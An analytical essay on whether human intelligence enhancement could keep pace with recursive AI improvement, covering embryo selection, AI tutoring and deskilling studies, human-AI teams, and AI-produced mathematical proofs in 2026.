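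Companies now sell predictions of embryos' intelligence, so the first of those delays is largely over, but few parents have used these predictions. Attitudes could change quickly. Bostrom notes that the share of Americans who said they would use IVF to treat infertility rose from 18 per cent a few years before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 to 53 per cent shortly afterwards. However, in a 2004 poll only 28 per cent approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence.

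Emulation would take the longest to achieve, but each round of improvement after that would be the shortest, because an improved copy would already be trained and could think much faster than a living researcher. Experiments on living tissue would still run at their usual speed, but this loop would resemble the AI loop much more than it would resemble embryo selection.

### Twenty-five years and three months

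Suppose, for illustration, that a human cycle takes 25 years and an AI cycle takes three months, roughly the time needed to train a new model. The AI loop would then run 100 times while the human loop ran once.

If the human cycle made researchers 50 per cent more productive, AI could match that by gaining 0.4 per cent in each of a hundred cycles. At 1 per cent per cycle, AI would become 2.7 times as productive. These figures assume that the gains do not shrink and that laboratories can find enough compute for that many generations of models. If an AI cycle took a whole year, AI would still need only 1.6 per cent per cycle to keep up.

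The human loop also has to improve researchers faster than research gets harder. If researchers became twice as productive every 25 years, their productivity would grow by about 2.8 per cent a year. Thorstad cites figures that imply productivity in drug research halved about every nine years. At that rate, drug research would keep getting less productive despite the enhancement. Stricter regulation probably caused some of the decline, but a new enhancement would have to satisfy the same regulators.

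So enhancement through drugs, implants or embryos is unlikely to sustain acceleration by itself. Embryo selection also fails the condition Ord proved for a mathematical singularity, because children cannot grow up in ever shorter times. In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky expected a runaway loop to move at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. A loop that has to wait for children to grow up is far slower than either.

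Enhancement can keep improving without any feedback. Each year's parents could use the latest genetic predictor, built by unenhanced researchers, and each year's children might be slightly more able than the previous year's. Feedback begins only when some of those children grow up and improve the method.

### Selecting again before anyone is born

Repeated selection in the laboratory seems to avoid the 25-year wait between generations. Sparrow notes in *In vitro eugenics* that scientists could use eggs and sperm grown from stem cells to produce several human generations without anyone being born.

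Bostrom thought each round of embryo selection might take six months or less. Five rounds would then take at most two and a half years, compared with about 125 years for five ordinary generations. But someone would still have to carry the final embryo for nine months, and the child would need another 25 years to become a researcher, so the whole process would take about 28 years.

The laboratory rounds therefore make one enhancement larger without adding iterations of the feedback loop. None of the intermediate embryos grows up to suggest a better method for the next round, so the same researchers, with the same abilities, do all the selecting.

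Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). Benson-Tilsen guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion, researchers could develop a much stronger method, using lab-grown eggs and sperm, in five to ten years. The children would then need the usual time to grow up.

### Exceptional people without a loop

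Enhancement could change science even if it never fed back on itself. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of creating many people whose problem-solving ability is seven standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion would reach that level, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

If a method raised children's expected IQ by 50 points, and they varied around the new average as much as people do now, about one in 8,000 would reach Benson-Tilsen's goal, or about 120 in a million. No test can measure ability at that level, so these numbers only roughly illustrate why he wants to enhance so many people. He also thinks that wisdom, curiosity and persistence would be harder to raise than IQ. They would have to occur by chance in some of the most intelligent children, which is more likely if there are more children.

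A small gain matters more if many people receive it. In a country with four million births a year, about 5,400 of the children would be expected to have an IQ above 145. If every couple chose an embryo with an expected gain of 7 points, and the spread of scores stayed the same, the number would rise to about 22,600. If only one couple in a hundred did so, it would rise by about 170.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion for a larger gain of 12 points. He expected almost no effect on society within a generation if 0.25 per cent of parents used the method. If 10 per cent did, he thought enhanced people would make up a large fraction of Harvard's undergraduates.

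Some ways to increase the number of able researchers need no new technology. Iodine deficiency in early life can permanently lower intelligence, and Bostrom notes that adding iodine to table salt costs a few cents per person a year. A participant in *SRG 4* put the average gain at 3 to 4 IQ points. Iodised salt is unlikely to start an intelligence explosion, but it could let many more people become scientists.

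### The case for enhancing people first

Some people who fear superhuman AI want to enhance humans before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make this case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main concern is alignment, the problem of building an AI whose aims are good for people. They think this problem is solvable, but they also think today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right.

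Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. Most sciences survive such mistakes because researchers can try again, but they believe a mistake with the first superintelligence would kill everyone. They also reject asking AI to solve the problem, because an AI that could do so would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and nobody would know how to check its answer.

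People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might do better. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that such people would notice when they were fooling themselves and expect an idea to work only when it really would. They would also come "pre-aligned", because they would share other humans' basic emotions and motives.

The argument may underestimate what AI can contribute. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one problem in AI safety. But answers to that problem could be scored clearly, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about problems whose answers nobody knows how to score.

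Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) adds a "reversal test" in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He argues that making everyone less intelligent would probably not reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the current level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so raising it would probably help. He admits this is not a proof, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) he gives a reason to doubt it. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a sudden change could make dangerous technology harder to regulate.

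His better argument is that helping usually takes more understanding than harming. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. If the same is true of AI, new ideas should improve safety more than they increase danger. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, suggests that smarter people could also design better treaties and institutions. If smarter people made medicine and technology advance quickly, there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

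Bostrom has said that enhancing people first may be the most attractive route to machine superintelligence. He thought genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, but he did not expect enhanced people to keep up with machines. He thought drugs were unlikely to raise intelligence dramatically, and that implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence because of their health risks and the brain's other bottlenecks.

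None of these arguments requires a loop. One generation of sufficiently able people would be enough, provided that it arrived in time.

### Would they arrive in time?

A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. If Jack Clark's forecast is right, an AI system will probably be able to build its own successor before that child turns two.

A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected artificial general intelligence in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that. The reader's "wild guess" for useful human enhancement was about 50 years, because a first, lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood safely before anyone attempted larger changes. Bostrom's sum of 35 to 45 years is not much shorter.

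Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody knows when superhuman AI will come, so faster enhancement is valuable even if it will probably be too late. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone builds an AI that kills everyone, until enhanced people find a way to end the danger. Humanity's chance of surviving until then is about 8 per cent if they take 50 years and about 13 per cent if they take 40. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, finding it ten years sooner would add only about one percentage point.

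The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had only a one-in-ten chance, the 5 points would shrink to half a point.

A more direct reply is to slow AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think enhancement can work alongside an AI race, even if today's AI helps develop it. They expect that even a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the alignment problem, so they want governments to stop the race first. Benson-Tilsen points out that, if there is a pause, speeding up enhancement by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. He also asks what a pause would achieve if nobody used it to work on a permanent solution.

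This answers the objection only if the pause can last long enough. With embryo selection, the pause would need to last about 25 years for the first enhanced researchers to start work. A method that worked in adults could shorten the wait, but nobody has one. The plan's success may depend more on international politics than on biology.

### Whose research would speed up?

Enhanced scientists could decide to build AI instead of making it safe. Bostrom thought enhancement would lead machines to overtake people sooner, because smarter people would advance computer science faster.

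In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes large training runs from theoretical research into new kinds of AI. Theoretical research depends more on difficult ideas, so it would probably gain more from enhancement. It is also harder to regulate, because a small group can do it on ordinary computers, while governments can detect a large data centre by its chips and electricity use.

Safety research might gain less from human enhancement than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can try many ideas in parallel and quickly see which ones work. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment offers fewer useful experiments, and that researchers often have to understand one constraint before they can make progress on the next.

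Enhancement might not help even if it sped up work on alignment and superhuman AI equally. Suppose alignment would take 40 years and superhuman AI 20. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would take 20 and 10 years. Superhuman AI would still come first, and people would have ten fewer years to prevent it.

Benson-Tilsen replies in the first essay that more intelligent AI researchers might recognise the danger and stop, and that their colleagues would find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were obviously more able. So far, though, many very intelligent people are building AI, and a reader with an estimated IQ of 145 pointed out that almost none of the millions of people who score higher are trying to reduce the risk from it.

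The objection is therefore strong if enhancement comes before any restraint on AI research. It is weaker if restraint comes first, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, although theoretical work could still continue undetected.

### Who would get it, and what would they want?

If only the rich could afford enhancement, they might use it to gain more wealth and power. They might also form a close community that shared blind spots and trusted its own judgement too much. Bostrom expected competition between countries to spread the technology, since those that refused it could fall behind in science, the economy and war. Such competition would widen access, but it would also pressure parents and governments that had good reasons to refuse.

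Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to be available to everyone. He argues that a technology helps people escape society's rules if only a few have it, but also helps the majority enforce those rules if everyone can use it. In the second essay he assumes open access throughout, because he considers restricted access largely unworkable and hard to justify morally.

Open access makes it impossible to reserve enhancement for people with good intentions. Benson-Tilsen asks readers to imagine a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Something similar could happen to society if enhancement raised IQ, which researchers can measure, and left wisdom unchanged.

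His partial answer is that good judgement is itself a difficult mental skill, so intelligence should help with it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on choosing the right people. They imagine a team of visibly altruistic researchers whose intelligence rises slowly, in an institution with well-designed incentives, and they accept that people could reasonably fear a grab for power. They are probably right that a modestly enhanced human would be easier to understand than an AI. But ordinary human motives include ambition and cruelty, and many intelligent people have acted on both.

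Choosing the right people is also much easier with adults, who have a record of how they treat others. But the method closest to producing a large gain is embryo selection, and embryos have no such record.

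## Can AI and human enhancement strengthen each other?

Rough estimates suggest that the AI loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, and the human loop is much too slow. But two loops that would each slow down alone can accelerate together if AI makes people more capable and those people then speed up work on AI.

### Two weak loops

The simplest model has two quantities, AI capability and human ability. Each affects its own rate of improvement and the other's, which gives four elasticities. The values below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

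| A rise of 1 per cent in | speeds up AI progress by | speeds up human improvement by |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | 0.6 per cent | 0.2 per cent (weak case) or 0.5 per cent (strong case) |
| Human ability | 0.5 per cent (weak case) or 0.7 per cent (strong case) | 0.3 per cent |

AI's effect on itself is 0.6 and people's effect on themselves is 0.3. Both are below 1, so neither loop sustains itself. The AI loop falls short by 0.4 and the human loop by 0.7. Together they accelerate if the product of the two cross-effects is greater than the product of these gaps:

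(people's effect on AI) × (AI's effect on people) > (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28

Cunningham and colleagues derive this condition for two kinds of algorithm, one that makes AI cheaper to train and one that makes it cheaper to run. The same mathematics applies to any two quantities that improve each other.

In the weak case, the product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so growth fades. In the strong case, it is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so growth accelerates. If AI capability rises by 1 per cent in the strong case, human ability rises by about 0.71 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.7), including the human loop's own feedback. That speeds up AI progress by 0.5 per cent, and AI's effect on itself adds 0.6. The total of 1.1 is just over the threshold of 1, compared with 0.74 in the weak case.

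AI and human enhancement form a joint loop only if each strengthens the other. If either effect is missing, AI that no longer depended on human ability could accelerate while people stayed as they were.

The condition determines whether the loops would accelerate, but not when, and a child from a selected embryo needs about 25 years to become a researcher. Suppose that AI capability starts out growing at 100 per cent a year and human ability stays fixed. With a self-effect of 0.6, AI's growth rate would fall to about 9 per cent by year 25, when the first enhanced researchers would be starting work.

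Depending on a slower-growing technology can also hold back a faster-growing one. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) models two technologies that draw on each other's knowledge. The one whose research effort grows more slowly benefits from the link, but the other grows more slowly than it would alone. The paper also finds that patenting in a technology tends to grow faster when patenting in related technologies does. It therefore seems common for technologies to affect each other's growth, but patent data cannot measure how large this effect is between AI and human ability.

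### What AI does for brain research and genetics

Brain-computer interfaces already rely heavily on AI. Erler and Müller note that AI algorithms interpret the brain data these devices collect. The speech implant that a man with ALS used at home also used a language model to choose his words.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, went further by giving the user an AI "copilot". The system records brain activity without surgery. A neural network finds patterns in the recordings, and a Kalman filter, which combines predictions with noisy measurements, estimates which way the person wants to move. The system adjusts these estimates during use. The copilot then shares control of a cursor or robotic arm with the user.

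With the copilot, healthy participants hit targets with the cursor at 2.1 times their previous rate, and a paralysed participant at 3.9 times. The paralysed participant could not use the robotic arm to pick up objects and put them down in sequence without the copilot, but succeeded 93 per cent of the time with it.

This is a large gain for someone who cannot move, but much weaker evidence that AI and human enhancement can form a loop in which each improves the other. Only one paralysed person took part, and the healthy participants could have used a mouse. The copilot also did some of the steering, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better decoding of brain signals.

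This experiment used a convolutional neural network. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) recount that this type of network was inspired by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of how the brain processes what we see in stages. Over about sixty years, brain research thus improved AI, which then improved a device for reading the brain. This didn't require anyone to become more intelligent, so knowledge of the brain can help AI even if enhancement never works.

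AI software also made the recent maps of fly and mouse brains possible, because tracing so many nerve cells by hand would have taken too much labour. But a wiring map does not improve anyone's abilities, and better software cannot recover details that the images did not capture.

AI may help gene editing more than embryo selection. The best genetic scores used to select embryos may already be nearly as accurate as current data allow, so a better algorithm alone might improve them little. AlphaGenome, a model that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, predicts how changing a letter of DNA would affect the activity of genes, which could help researchers choose what to edit. But researchers are still far from predicting how those changes in activity would affect a person's ability to reason.

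### Learning with AI

Tutoring is the fastest of these routes, because an adult researcher could learn something useful from an AI this week. It also has the best experimental evidence, and in some of the experiments AI left people worse off.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions designed to protect learning. Practice grades were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor than among students who had no AI.

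When the researchers then took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, so a student who would otherwise have got 60 marks got about 50. The GPT Base students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm, but despite their large advantage in practice, the students who used it did no better without AI than those who had never had it.

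In a November 2026 review for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found a similar divide. AI seemed more likely to help students who used it to understand new material than those who had it produce their work, although neither use helped consistently. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection had strong evidence of cause and effect.

One of these studies compared text problems on an American mathematics platform, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. In supervised tests, where cheating was difficult, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems.

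More encouragingly, American college students who used ordinary chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. In some studies the gains were still there three days to a week later. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether they last much longer. Students often enjoyed learning with AI even when they learned no more than others, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether AI has made them more able.

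### Doctors who lose the tool

Experienced scientists have less to learn from a tutor than students do, and more skill to lose. The closest evidence comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as they work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent with AI.

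In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists in Poland who had got used to working with AI. Their detection rate in examinations without AI was 28.4 per cent before their clinics introduced the system and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This looks like a loss of skill, but nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain the drop instead.

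A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it, and after they lost it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
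|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent was statistically significant. The apparent lasting benefit in the 36.3 per cent figure almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and those three had found fewer polyps than most of the others from the start.

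The trial could have missed a small loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final rate of about 23 to 31 per cent. A fall as large as the one in Poland would put the rate just outside this range, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. There were too few doctors to conclude either that AI erodes expert skill or that it leaves it intact.

AI might even help beginners build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations. But they used existing records of only six endoscopists, so differences between the individuals could explain the result.

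### Better results or better people?

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors got better results with AI but were no better without it. Erler and Müller use a calculator to draw the same distinction between better results and better ability. It gives us the right answer by doing the multiplication for us, not by improving our mathematics. They call both kinds of improvement "intellectual augmentation" and count it as enhancement only if the person's own functioning changes.

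The distinction hardly matters to a patient on the day of an examination, but ignoring it in the model would count the same gain twice. If a researcher produces four times as much with an AI agent, the AI loop already includes that gain. It counts toward human ability only to the extent that the researcher would still be more productive, or make better decisions, with the same AI as everyone else.

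Lost skill matters even if the AI is always available, because people have to catch its mistakes. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Chan and colleagues worry about the same loss of expertise in AI research. If such losses outweighed the benefits of learning with AI, AI's effect on people would be negative and the joint loop would slow progress. In the weak case, changing that effect from 0.2 to −0.2 lowers the total from 0.74 to 0.46.

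### Do better researchers still speed up AI?

In the other half of the joint loop, enhanced people would improve AI. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers today, or if they worked ten times slower. If so, enhancing researchers should speed up progress, though not necessarily by as much.

Cunningham and colleagues give some evidence that people still contribute something AI cannot easily replace. Their evidence comes from a contest in which programmers try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Interviews with contributors suggest that each 1 per cent improvement costs roughly $2,500 of human labour. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. People's progress did not level off nearly as fast. The agent's results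 come from a single run on one task, and newer models may get further before they stall.

As AI takes over more of the work, making people more able could matter much more or much less. Suppose a research project takes ten days, nine for AI's steps and one for decisions that only people can make. If people decide twice as fast, the project takes 9.5 days, which is only about 5 per cent faster. Now suppose AI becomes a hundred times as fast, with people at their original speed. The project takes 1.09 days, nearly all of it human decisions, and doubling people's speed would make it about 85 per cent faster. Anthropic's report that human review has become a bottleneck suggests that parts of AI research are moving towards the second case.

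This lasts only until AI can make the decisions itself. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If that developer also employed 2,000 human researchers, doubling their output through enhancement would increase its total research labour by about 0.2 per cent.

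People's effect on AI could therefore grow for years and then collapse. Enhancement would contribute most to the joint loop just before AI could improve without human help, and methods that take 25 years could easily arrive too late. Better training or a drug for working researchers would be more likely to arrive in time, but drugs have produced only small gains so far.

### Groups of people and AI

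Perhaps the next gains will come from how people and AI work together, even if neither improves much alone. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in Science, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect an intelligence explosion to grow out of billions of people and AI systems in shifting groups, which they call "centaurs". One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people. They argue that the usual picture of one machine improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

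They argue, partly from history, that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Besides language, they point to writing and law, which let institutions coordinate work over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

They also cite their own research on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which produce something like a debate between different points of view before answering. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. Other models developed more of it during training that rewarded only correct answers.

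This is good evidence that several perspectives can be better than one, but all those perspectives were inside an AI, so it doesn't show that any of them has to be human. Evans and colleagues expect hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, alongside eight billion people. The historical examples have the same weakness, because until recently people could only form groups with other people.

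Groups of humans and AI do not automatically outperform their best member. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, barely more than the 74 per cent scored by those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with access might have done better with more practice or a better way of sharing the work, but they would have had to improve by 16 percentage points just to match GPT-4.

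Evans and colleagues would probably answer that this is a failure of organisation. They want AI developers to draw on a century of research into team size, hierarchy and disagreement, and to build institutions with fixed roles, as a court has a judge, lawyers and a jury. A mixed group could also be worth having even when people are not its best researchers, because someone has to check powerful AI systems and decide what they should be used for. But this does not show that people would speed up the group's discoveries.

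An experiment could test that claim by giving the same research problem and budget to a team of people, a team of AI agents and a mixed team. Anthropic's test of AI agents on an open safety problem included a human team and an AI team but no mixed team.

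## What has AI discovered, and what did people contribute?

AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026. People posed the problems and are still working out what many of the answers mean. In experimental sciences, people still do much more of the work.

The first of these results to get wide attention came in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow (Gasarch, *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had only begun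 training on 28 August. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

OpenAI chose which problems to try. It gave the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the model solved fewer than 10 per cent of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

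Mathematicians usually have to choose their problems carefully, because they can spend years on a bad one. A company that can attempt a problem with a few hours of compute can try thousands and keep whatever works. But it still relies on questions that mathematicians decided were worth asking.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. The goal is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers can turn many problems in chip design and scheduling into puzzles of this kind.

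In 1999, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the worst-case time needed to solve this puzzle grows exponentially with the number of switches, n. Under their hypothesis, every algorithm would need at least about 2^(c·n) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Fortnow and Gasarch explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers valued the hypothesis because it implied that many other problems were hard too. For example, if the hypothesis is true, no method for finding k people in a crowd who all know one another is much faster than checking every group of k.

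On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The AI's algorithm takes roughly this many steps, where C is a constant:

2^(C·n·log log n / √log n)

As n grows, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, so it eventually falls below c·n for any c Impagliazzo and Paturi might have chosen.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is still about two-thirds of n when n is 2^100. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the fastest version of the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables (switches) and clauses (rules). No computer could store such a puzzle, so the result, though a major advance in theory, will not help anyone design a chip.

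Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), soon afterwards. According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (very roughly ten million words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

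People did more of the checking and explaining of OpenAI's version. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. The company asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead that work. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who helped check the refutation of their own hypothesis. Xu Yue (2026) reports in China Science Daily's *OpenAI Used AI to Refute a Foundational Assumption* that OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. The team plans to write a proof that people can follow from start to finish, and to hold one review meeting online by the end of 2026 and another in person in 2027.

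Other researchers moved faster. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, aiming for clarity rather than the fastest possible algorithm. By comparison, complexity theorists waited more than a decade for Irit Dinur's simpler proof of the PCP theorem, a result from the early 1990s about proofs that a reader can check by looking at only a few symbols. One refutation is too little evidence for a general rule, but people can evidently simplify some AI proofs quickly once they know the result is true and have a full argument to work from.

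The refutation removed the main support for many results about the difficulty of other problems, but Fortnow and Gasarch point out that those results may still be true. People now have to find other reasons to believe them, or faster algorithms that show they are false. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

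### The Unique Games Conjecture

Many practical problems are too hard to solve perfectly, so programmers settle for a solution close to the best one. In the Max Cut problem, they divide a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An efficient method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. For years nobody knew whether a better guarantee was possible.

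In 2002, the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would settle this and many similar questions. It concerns maps on which every region gets one of a fixed number of colours. Each rule links two regions, and the colour of either region determines what the other must be. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because you can colour one region and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a map where the best colouring satisfies 99 per cent of the rules from one where no colouring satisfies even 1 per cent. This means that an efficient method for telling them apart would also solve 3-SAT and thousands of other difficult problems efficiently. If he was right, beating 87.8 per cent on Max Cut is also NP-hard.

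OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture. The complexity theorist Aaronson describes it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her, and she sent him her first impressions that night.

The proof's central construction struck Moshkovitz most. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, which records a value with so much repetition that a few spot checks can expose a false record. The standard "long code" uses 2^k bits to record one of k colours, or 1,024 bits for ten colours. A noise test then compares two entries at slightly different positions, which should nearly always match if the record is valid. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's model had invented "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a complicated recursion, rather than using the long code or a known shorter one.

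Her comments are good evidence that AI can do more than combine existing methods, although she wrote them after a single evening with the paper. She also suspects there may be a proof based on a more natural code, the half-space code. If a person finds that proof, it could become the version other mathematicians learn, even though a machine proved the theorem first.

Moshkovitz thought the paper was terribly written. It cited earlier work without explaining how the proof got around known obstacles to using that work, and some of the citations seemed irrelevant. She found it "impossible to read it without AI help", but she needed her expertise to know what to ask. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction guaranteed, it put the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

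Human proofs can be hard to read too. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on an early handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he started presenting the details, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, which Fortnow didn't have.

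Mathematicians are in a similar position with many of the AI proofs. The Unique Games proof has a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so people can be convinced that the theorem is true long before anyone can explain why. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of its proofs had been understood by a human yet.

### What people still check

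The proof checker Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but a person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to check that they express what mathematicians intended. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly slower algorithm than the one in the paper.

Some of the October manuscripts had no formal version at first. In *Complexity and Lean*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain that facts too obvious to mention on paper, such as that a computer can quickly carry out a series of simple operations, can take a lot of work to formalise. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

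### Five pages and 17.4 million lines

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about linear operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another, for example by rotating or stretching it. If you spin a globe, every point on its axis stays on the axis, and every point in the plane of the equator stays in that plane. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation.

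A Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry and can have infinitely many dimensions. In one example, each vector is an endless list of numbers. Consider the operator that moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero at the front, turning (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, …). It maps no line through the origin into itself, but it turns any list that starts with zero into another that starts with zero, so those lists form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator, meaning one that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its vectors.

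The answer was not obvious. In 1987, the mathematician Per Enflo published a paper of about 100 pages in which he built an operator with no such subspace, but on a more general kind of space than a Hilbert space. In 2023, he posted an argument that every operator on a Hilbert space has one, but Claude's counterexample shows that some do not.

The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (December 2026) that an internal model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The argument is five pages long, so specialists can read it without waiting for someone to shorten it, and people may have much less to do here than they did for Unique Games. After three days, it is too early to know whether people will find a better explanation or a use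 for the method.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* on 20 November that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had got Anthropic's models to prove a more general version. The formal proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take about 200 days to read at one line per second without a break.

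Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other. The close timing suggests that the results depended more on how capable the models had become than on one team's luck or insight.

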